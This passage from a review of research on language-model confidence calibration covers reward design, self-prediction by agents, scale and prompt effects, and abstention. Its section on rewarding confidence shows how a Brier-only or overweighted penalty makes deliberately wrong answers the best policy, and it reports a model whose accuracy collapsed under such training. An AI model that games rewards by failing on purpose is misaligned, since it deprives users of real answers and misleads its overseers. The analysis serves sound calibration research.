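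Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On academic and medical questions, it began to follow accuracy only later, and only on the questions the models had trained on. When the researchers read confidence from the middle of the network, it still followed consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy in arithmetic disappeared. This suggests the formula probably wasn't just copying the answer probabilities from the end of the network.

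Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency first-person metacognition, because it depends on the model's internal state. They call tracking accuracy third-person, because the model learns it from its results, as an observer could. People's confidence has a similar weakness, since people in Koriat's research felt sure they knew an answer when a wrong one came readily to mind.

The study covers only small models, compressed to save memory, answering factual and arithmetic questions. Larger models that reason before answering may detect some errors that these models made consistently.

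### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of training a separate prediction, developers can train a model to state better confidence along with its answers. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt many questions and makes the kinds of output that earned more reward more likely. Ordinary training of reasoning models gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty, so the reward for an answer with outcome $c$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and stated confidence $q$ is

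$$c-(q-c)^2$$

Because the Brier score is proper, the best confidence to state is the true probability $p$ of being right. The expected penalty is then $p(1-p)$, and the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The point for being right is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore always get the maximum reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with only this penalty, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions.

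A penalty that is too large can have a similar effect on hard questions only. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. A real attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns zero. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this reward lowered accuracy on questions about a set of documents from 63% to 53% for the easy ones and from 21% to 10% for the hard ones. It made almost no difference on one set of maths problems, but accuracy collapsed on another. The formula shows when a model would gain by failing on purpose, but not whether the model will learn to do so in training.

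Damani and colleagues used their reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Some questions came with both of these paragraphs, some with only one and some with neither. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets.

| Training | Same kind: correct | Same kind: ECE | Same kind: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
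|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, with a separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training, which supports the view that ordinary reinforcement learning contributes to overconfidence. The combined reward roughly halved the original calibration error on those datasets, to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large.

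The reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the model trained with the correctness reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis.

These results don't show that the model learned about itself. Anyone who reads the prompt can see that a paragraph is missing, and the separate predictor did nearly as well on the same kind of question. On maths, the predictor ranked answers better than the model did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The model did better on the other datasets, but the predictor had trained on a different model's answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of self-knowledge from that of the training data.

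Other methods score only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewards a model for accurate confidence in an answer it has already given. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a form of the Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence numbers, so the model scores best by putting all the probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

Even rewards that favour honest confidence can leave models with different errors. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards that are highest on average when a model states its true probability of being correct, but that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Models generally ended up more overconfident when the penalty for overconfidence was lighter. A model that hasn't fully learned to judge its chances will tend to make the error that is penalised less.

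### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent working on a long task needs to estimate the chance that the whole attempt will succeed before the outcome is known. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state this chance at every step, and rewarded each estimate according to how the attempt ended.

In the first experiments, the model trained on recorded attempts at household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. AUROC rose from near chance to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 respectively. But a predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Failed attempts often run longer, so reaching a late step is evidence of failure. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81.

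The model then trained while carrying out household tasks. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that failure was common. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

The model did get better at ranking, however, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. Hathidara had chosen AUROC on these comparisons as the main test before the experiment, and none of the trained versions met the criterion. They had become better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail.

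An outsider could learn to recognise hard tasks from the same record, so it would be more distinctive for a model to know that a particular attempt is going badly. There is some evidence that models can learn this. In the text adventures, training on live attempts improved the comparison within tasks by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the whole attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also found that hidden states could be used to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, so part of the difficulty may be getting a model to express this information.

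### A planned experiment that failed

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered a plan to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to state useful confidence. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers.

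The training lowered AUROC on new questions from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. The model therefore saw few examples of when to be unsure, and stating 95% confidence every time was close to the best policy.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance. Cacioli treats the result as exploratory because the change came after the planned experiment had failed. Almost all of the model's stated confidences were either 5% or 95%, and 22% of the answers given 5% were right, compared with 77% of those given 95%. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, so the training had changed the answers as well as the confidence.

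The original model's hidden states contained better information about correctness than its stated judgements did. Simple classifiers trained on those states had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on which part of the network and which point in the text the states came from. This is a reason for caution about the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 in Yax and colleagues' study, because changing how a judgement is extracted from a model can make a large difference even when the model stays the same.

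### A learned skill, with some self-knowledge

There is strong evidence that predicting correctness is a general skill. An unrelated model can learn it from the target model's record of right and wrong answers, the skill carries over to models the predictor has never seen, and knowing the target's name adds little. The evidence that training also draws on self-knowledge is weaker and depends on what counts as self-knowledge. Confidence that follows a model's own consistency reflects its internal state. But Yax and colleagues didn't test whether another model could predict that consistency equally well. It probably could if models tend to be sure about the same questions.

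Xiao and colleagues' comparison may also have made any benefit of self-knowledge hard to detect, because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, where a record of past results is most useful. A more revealing experiment would train the target model and another model on the target's record, then test both on unfamiliar subjects. If the target's own consistency gives it information the other model lacks, its advantage should be larger there.

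A different model may be better at catching a model's errors than the model itself. Training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers helps least in detecting the mistakes it makes consistently on unfamiliar subjects, and a second model with different knowledge has a better chance of catching them.

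## How the wording of a confidence question and its scale change the answer

Changing a prompt can affect a model's confidence in three ways. It can raise or lower confidence on every question, change which questions get higher confidence, or lead the model to give a different answer, which may have a different chance of being correct.

Suppose a model answers five questions and then rates the same five answers under three wordings of the confidence question.

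| Question | Answer | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | Wrong | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | Right | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| 5 | Right | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Average | 60% right | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The ratings from wordings A and B correlate perfectly, but B's are 20 points higher on every question. A's average rating matches the share of right answers, so B is overconfident by 20 points on average, and subtracting 20 from each of its ratings would fix this. Wording C has the same average as A, but its ratings rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and raising or lowering them all by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking.

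The table doesn't show the third effect because the answers stay the same. A prompt that makes a model reason first can improve its calibration just by improving its answers, as happened in Fang and colleagues' study. A study of wording therefore needs to hold the answers fixed or report accuracy under each prompt.

### Scales from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang kept the wording the same and changed only the numbers on the scale. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and LLaMA-4-Maverick, answered about 3,100 questions on academic subjects, school maths and common misconceptions, and rated their confidence in each answer as a whole number. The prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty.

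When models reported their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini reported 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20. The averages include a seventh model, Llama-3-8B, which the researchers added later. Meta-d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′.

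| Scale | Meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The difference probably arises because models can't give the numbers they often choose, such as 90, 95 and 100, when the scale ends at 20. GPT-5.2's reports on the academic questions became more varied on this scale, and their entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, even though the scale has only about a fifth as many numbers. Better answers don't explain the difference, because each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point.

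Models adjusted poorly to unusual scales. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, they kept reporting numbers near the top, and the ratio fell in all six models, including from 0.92 to 0.69 in GPT-5.2. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of each model's reports were clearly outside the scale. At least 58% were multiples of five, although only seven of the 36 allowed numbers are.

### What the ratio in this study measures

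The ratio in the table is supposed to correct for skill at the task, as Maniscalco and Lau's M-ratio does. Their d′ comes from the answers, and their meta-d′ comes from the confidence ratings. But Dai and Wang describe calculating both from the confidence ratings, with the same formula:

$$z(\text{share of right answers with high confidence})-z(\text{share of wrong answers with high confidence})$$

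Only the cutoff for "high" can differ. If that is how they did it, the ratio compares one measure of confidence with another and doesn't correct for skill.

The results suggest that the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ depends on how accurate a model's answers are. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its ratio gives a d′ between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. On a balanced task with two options, that range of accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.8. GPT-5.2 has a ratio of 0.92 and Qwen3-30B has a ratio of 0.62, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 judges itself better, because it also gives better answers.

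Comparing one model on two scales is safer because its accuracy hardly changes, but the meta-d′/d′ ratio can still exaggerate the benefit of switching. When LLaMA-4-Scout switched from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale, its meta-d′ rose by 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, while its ratio rose by 9%, from 0.76 to 0.83. If d′ had been based on the answers, it would have stayed almost the same, so meta-d′ and the ratio should have risen by similar percentages.

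Meta-d′ can also change when the model's reports don't. The researchers converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and counted confidence as high above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.9. A report of 95 is 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, but on the 60–100 scale it is only (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875. Suppose a model gives the same reports on both scales:

| Report | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
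| 90 | 20% | 60% |
| 95 | 60% | 30% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% |

On the 0–100 scale, reports of 95 and 100 both count as high. These include 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so meta-d′ is 1.09. On the 60–100 scale, only 100 counts as high, which includes 20% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Meta-d′ falls to 0.44, even though the answers are in the same order on both scales. AUROC would show whether the real models' rankings got worse, but the researchers report it only for the 0–100 scale.

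The improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) on the 0–20 scale also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. On the academic questions, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE improved by 0.033 with equal-width bins and by 0.003 with equal-count bins.

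The study is good evidence that models' confidence ratings cluster on a few round numbers and that the scale affects which numbers appear, but weaker evidence that a 0–20 scale makes the ratings more informative.

### Stated confidence against token confidence

Researchers have disagreed about whether to ask a model for its confidence or calculate it from the model's outputs. *Just Ask for Calibration*, a 2023 paper by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Xiong, Hu and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence.

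These results don't settle whether token confidence is better. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and counted how often each answer appeared in ten samples. Xiong and colleagues also based their measure on repeated answers.

Kim and Kang tested whether the choice of prompt could determine which better predicts correctness, a model's stated confidence or the probability of its answer's tokens. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model gave a short guess and the probability that the guess was right, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues' paper. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, changed only the text before the answer, and recalculated the probability of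 the answer's tokens, averaged so that long answers weren't penalised.

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout. Token confidence changed a great deal:

| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 15% | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 19% | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 56% | 0.722 |
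| The full prompt, asking for a guess and a probability | 73% | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token confidence after a bare question, but worse after the full prompt. The change in AUROC means that their ranking changed as well as the level of confidence.

After the bare question, the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304. Using the full prompt instead changed that difference by an average of 0.287, ignoring the direction of the change. In eight of the 20 combinations, the method with the lower ECE switched, and the margins of error excluded a tie under both prompts. There were also eight such switches in AUROC.

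Whether the bare question or the full prompt gives the better ECE depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose token confidence averages 15% after the bare question and 73% after the full prompt. If 70% of the answers are right, average confidence is 55 points too low after the bare question and 3 points too high after the full prompt. If 30% are right, it is 15 points too low after the bare question and 43 points too high after the full prompt. In the experiment, the full prompt never gave the better ECE for token confidence when fewer than half of the answers were right.

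Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess. A chat model may normally answer a bare question with a whole sentence, so the single word "Canberra" is an unlikely reply even if the model's sentences would almost always name Canberra. Token confidence would then partly measure whether the answer is in the model's usual form. This would also explain why the text mattered much less on multiple-choice questions for four of the five models, since those prompts always asked for a single letter.

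The main result therefore depends on starting from the bare question. The difference in ECE changed by only 0.113 between the short-guess instruction and the full prompt, and which method was better never clearly changed. Reading token confidence from the prompt that produced the answer avoids the most extreme comparison, and the researchers recommend this when a model is deciding whether to give its own answer. The shift from the bare question to the full prompt was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

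A different weakness of stated confidence is that it depends on how the answer is written. The researchers gave models answers to trivia questions and asked only for the probability that each was right. Models rated the standard form of a right answer 11 percentage points higher than the first alternative form listed in the dataset, but only 7 points higher than a plausible wrong answer. When the right answer was in its alternative form, they rated the wrong answer 2 points higher.

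### Why paraphrases can still agree

Small changes in wording often make little difference. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence, between 0 and 1, on 100 factual questions. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence, and the other told it to accompany its answer with a confidence score. The ratings under the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search.

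*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with ten versions of the instructions for answering questions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The researchers compared confidence only between answers with the same meaning. On two sets of questions, the standard deviation of stated confidence across the ten versions averaged only 1 to 2 percentage points.

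These findings are compatible with the large effects above, partly because the experiments changed different things. Kale used the same scale in both prompts, whereas Dai and Wang changed it. Kim and Kang's largest effects were on token confidence, with stated confidence held fixed. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so Kale's result would be the same if one wording had raised every rating by 20 points.

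Confidence can also be stable because it hardly responds to anything. A model that states 95% for nearly every answer will state it under almost any wording. On PopQA, one of the question sets Xia and colleagues used, stated confidence barely changed with the instructions but had an ECE of 0.61. It also barely changed with the answer. A model's confidence in its answers to the same question differed by only about 3 to 7 points more when the answers had different meanings than when they had the same meaning.

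The researchers also simulated a judge that knew how hard each question was but ignored the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Paraphrases would not affect such a judge, so we would expect a model that judges only general difficulty to agree across wordings too. That agreement is therefore no evidence for the self-knowledge view.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. Four models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and again with ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely". The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls if one set of ratings is higher than the other. Wordings A and B in the opening example have an ordinary correlation of 1 but an intraclass correlation of 0.56. The models scored between 0.78 and 0.95, so the level and order of their confidence were fairly stable when words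 replaced numbers.

### Asking about effort and ability

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' main experiment tested whether other questions predict correctness better than a question about confidence. Twelve models attempted 38 tasks, including coding, science, translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the models rated their confidence, effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10. They also rated how pleasant the task was and how it affected their self-esteem and goals. The researchers treated low effort as a sign that the answer was probably right.

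For most models, another rating predicted which answers were right better than confidence did. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the best of seven ratings will often beat confidence by luck. But effort and ability were repeatedly the best ratings, and effort added more information to confidence than any other rating did. The ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

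Effort was most useful on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability more often worked better when the model only had to recall a fact. This makes sense because a difficult calculation usually takes more work than an easy one, but recalling a wrong fact needn't take more work than recalling a right one.

Asking about ability also worked about as well as more elaborate ways of asking about confidence. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89. Its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.88 when it rated each step of its solution, and 0.89 when it gave four guesses with a confidence for each. Both confidence prompts came from Xiong and colleagues' paper.

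The researchers also describe effort as better calibrated than confidence, but this is harder to interpret. An effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not itself a probability of being right, so its calibration depends on how the researchers convert it into one. AUROC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

Effort ratings may also reflect a task's general difficulty more than the model's self-knowledge. They kept much of their predictive value after the researchers controlled for prompt and response length and, separately, for outside ratings of difficulty. But the study didn't test whether one model's effort ratings predict another model's mistakes as well as its own.

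The benefit for decisions varied between models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered its likely effort before deciding whether to answer hard questions, 39% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 35% when it considered its confidence. For GPT-5.2 mini, both figures were about 46%.

### What makes confidence figures comparable

Kim and Kang measured how much several choices changed the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated and token confidence. Their figures give the average size of the changes, regardless of whether each was an increase or a decrease.

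| Choice | Change after a bare question | Change after the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting only exact matches as right | 0.181 | 0.005 |
| Using only the answer's first token | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Using another measure of calibration error | 0.005 to 0.027 | 0.004 to 0.010 |

All of these are smaller than the 0.287 change from replacing the bare question with the full prompt. To make its confidence figures comparable with others, a study therefore needs to report:

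- the full prompt, including the scale, what its endpoints mean, and whether the model gives its confidence before or after answering
- how often the model used each number, since an average of 90% could come from varied ratings or from the same number every time
- for token confidence, the exact text before the answer and how the researchers combined the token probabilities
- how they marked the answers, and the model's accuracy under each prompt
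- ECE with the type and number of bins, AUROC, and a margin of error for any difference between methods.

Published studies don't always give the full text that the model saw when researchers measured its confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 comparisons of stated confidence with other measures, covering 15 methods. For four of the methods, the published study didn't fully specify this text. Six methods used a prompt that asked for confidence, and nine used one that didn't.

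When the researchers corrected token confidence after the bare question, a correction based on results from the full prompt gave a Brier score 0.12 worse than one made for the bare question. A developer who changes the prompt therefore needs to check the correction, and any confidence cutoff for accepting answers, on a new set of marked answers.

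## How roles, ownership and expressed doubt change a model's judgement

A prompt can tell a model who is answering a question, whose answer it is rating, or how sure someone feels. A good judge ignores these details when they have no bearing on whether the answer is right, but they often change a language model's judgement.

### Experts, laypeople and demographic roles

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. The models read ten questions at a time and estimated how many they could answer correctly. They also made estimates for an expert in the subject, a layperson and a randomly chosen person, and answered the questions while playing each role. All three models gave the expert higher estimates than the layperson,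 but their accuracy hardly changed with the role.

The researchers measured how far a model overrates a role compared with itself:

$$(\text{estimate for role}-\text{score in role})-(\text{estimate for itself}-\text{own score})$$

Suppose a model predicts that it will get 7 questions right and gets 6. It then predicts that the expert will get 9, and gets 6 again when it plays the expert. Its overestimate is larger for the expert by (9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 2 questions. When the role doesn't affect accuracy, this equals the difference between the two predictions.

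The wording of the prompts makes the finding less surprising. When its accuracy was measured, the model was told that it was an expert. For the estimate, it was asked how many questions a person called A, who was described as an expert, would get right. It is sensible to expect an expert to beat a layperson. The estimate is a mistake only if it is read as a prediction of how the model will do when it plays the expert, which the prompt didn't ask for.

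A second experiment avoids this problem, because both prompts told the model that it was a person of a certain race, gender and age. Llama and Claude underestimated their accuracy in every group. They underestimated it more when playing women than men, and more when playing people aged 18–24 or over 55 than those in between. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less. The paper contradicts itself about race, saying in one place that models were more confident in Asian roles and in another that they were less confident. Accuracy again changed little, so the differences came mainly from the estimates and probably reflect stereotypes in the training text.

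### Asking for confidence before the answer

In these experiments, the models estimated their scores without answering the questions in the same prompt. Xu and colleagues call this Answer-Free Confidence Estimation and propose it as a way to reduce overconfidence. They compared it with several other methods, including asking the model to state its confidence with each answer and asking it to estimate its score after answering all ten questions. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) over nine sets of questions.

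| Model | Confidence with each answer | Estimate after ten answers | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

These averages come from the individual results because the paper's own column of averages swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o. The average reduction in ECE was 58% for Claude and 43% for GPT-4o.

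The last two columns are the fairest comparison, since both methods ask for one estimate per ten questions. The method improved estimates most on hard questions and made them worse on some easy ones. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its ECE rose from 0.014 with the first method to 0.171 because it became underconfident. On 100 difficult factual questions, GPT-4o got 36% right, and its average estimate fell from 78% when it answered first to 25% when it didn't. Much of the benefit may therefore come from lower confidence in general. One estimate for ten questions also can't show which answers to check.

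Xu and colleagues compared the models with the students in Moore and Healy's quizzes. The students' average score was 8.2 points out of 10 lower on the hard quizzes than on the easy ones, and their estimates of it were 7.1 points lower. The models' estimates changed less with difficulty. Llama-3.2-90B, an extra model the researchers tested, got 63% of high-school physics questions right and 42% of expert ones, but its estimate fell only from 80% to 74%. GPT-4o's estimates changed more with difficulty when it didn't answer the questions first, but still less than people's.

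The comparison is rough because the students had just taken the quiz, while the models hadn't attempted the questions. Quiz results also ranged from nearly all right to nearly all wrong, which makes a change in difficulty easier to notice.

### Whose answer it is

A chat consists of messages from the user and replies from the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answer in either place and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open models and GPT-5.2 on academic multiple-choice questions. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own:

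| How the researchers obtained confidence | Increase in six open models | Increase in GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The open models also showed the effect on maths problems, common misconceptions and questions without options.

The main experiment labelled each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so the model hadn't chosen most of these answers. The increase therefore comes more from the label than from any reasoning that led to the answer. Part of the increase may come from the wording, since the prompt for percentages used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

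Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. This improved calibration, but almost anything that lowered confidence would have done the same, because three quarters of the options were wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the method, the total was 198% to 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

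Even the Brier score can improve without better discrimination. If a quarter of the options are right, a judge who gives every option 60% has a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.4² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.31. Giving every option 40% instead improves the score to 0.21, but the judge still can't tell a right option from a wrong one.

A model can also favour its own answer when the answer isn't labelled as its own. Kim and Kang gave models answers without naming an author, and found that the models' stated confidence was biased towards their own wrong answers. This is easier to explain, because whatever led a model to an answer may also make that answer look plausible when the model judges it.

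### Holding on to an answer and giving it up

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily models change their answers. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave it advice supposedly from another model and let it answer again. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and its stated accuracy. The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".

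Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible, although seeing it gave Gemma no new information about the city it was asked about. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma's token confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the first answer hidden and 21 points too high with it visible. The tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

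In a control experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it wasn't simply copying.

Disagreement pushed confidence too far the other way. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

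$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.63$$

and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as much as the rule requires. In this example, a fall that large would leave the model 37% sure, so it would switch. Agreement raised Gemma's confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

When Gemma's first answer to a two-option question was hidden and an adviser who was right half the time disagreed with it, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Such advice is no better than guessing. Gemma sometimes changed hidden answers without any advice, so some of these switches would have happened anyway.

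Sycophancy doesn't explain both studies' results. It would make a model more confident in the user's answer, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite. It would also make a model give agreement extra weight, but Kumaran and colleagues found little sign of this. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too sensitive to criticism, but they didn't test this.

### One sentence of confidence or doubt

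An expression of doubt can also change what a model does next. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) gave reasoning models questions that they could answer alone or delegate to a tool, such as a web search. They interrupted each model at the end of its reasoning, added either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." to the same preceding text, and let the model continue.

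Sensitivity is the share of questions the model delegates after the doubtful sentence, minus the share it delegates after the confident one. Targeting measures whether adding a sentence changes the right decisions. A change is well targeted if the model starts delegating a question it gets wrong on its own, or stops delegating one it gets right on its own.

Suppose a model would get six of ten questions right on its own. It normally answers all ten itself, and still does after the confident sentence, but it delegates five after the doubtful one, so its sensitivity is 50 percentage points. If it would have got two of those five wrong, 40% of the changes are well targeted. That is no better than picking five questions at random, because it would get 40% of all ten wrong. If the five included all four questions it would have got wrong, 80% of the changes would be well targeted, 40 points better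 than chance.

Saxena and Upadhyay tested nine open models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The median sensitivity was 20.6 points. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, and the median advantage over random selection was only 2 points. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, had sensitivities of 53 to 70 points, but their targeting was at most 5 points better than chance.

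High sensitivity limits how good targeting can be, because a model that delegates everything when it reads a doubtful sentence can't be selective. But less sensitive models weren't reliably better at targeting. Qwen3-4B was an exception on one set of questions, with a sensitivity of 14 points and targeting 19 points better than chance.

The added sentence was unrelated to whether the model was right, so it couldn't identify mistakes by itself. The models did have some information about which questions they would get wrong. Without an added sentence, they delegated those questions more often than the ones they would get right, by a median of 5.6 points. They could have combined this information with the added sentence, but the changes in delegation that the sentences caused depended little on it.

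Interrupting a model without adding a sentence had almost no effect. Adding a neutral sentence usually had little effect, but one, "This is the answer I arrived at.", reduced Qwen3-32B's delegation by 31 points on one set of questions. Doubt or confidence expressed in the first person generally changed decisions at least as much as the same judgement from an expert.

### Penalties for wrong answers

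A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a good reason to answer fewer questions, but doesn't identify which ones to decline. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an incentive doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. A model should therefore answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and 99% sure when it is 100. The models' decisions and stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, even when the prompt included an instruction to use their confidence to decide.

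Scores improved when the researchers applied the rule themselves and discarded answers whose stated confidence was too low. But on HLE, a very hard test, all ten models still lost points on average at penalties of 10 or more, so they would have scored better by declining every question. Part of the improvement came from giving fewer answers. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, so the rule probably discarded most of its answers, and its losses almost disappeared.

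Kalai and colleagues' four leading models responded to a stated threshold, but not enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied the same kind of rule to 12 versions of small open models. Moon added a line to some prompts telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models declined to answer.

| Threshold | Rule alone | Rule and "I abstain" line |
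|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

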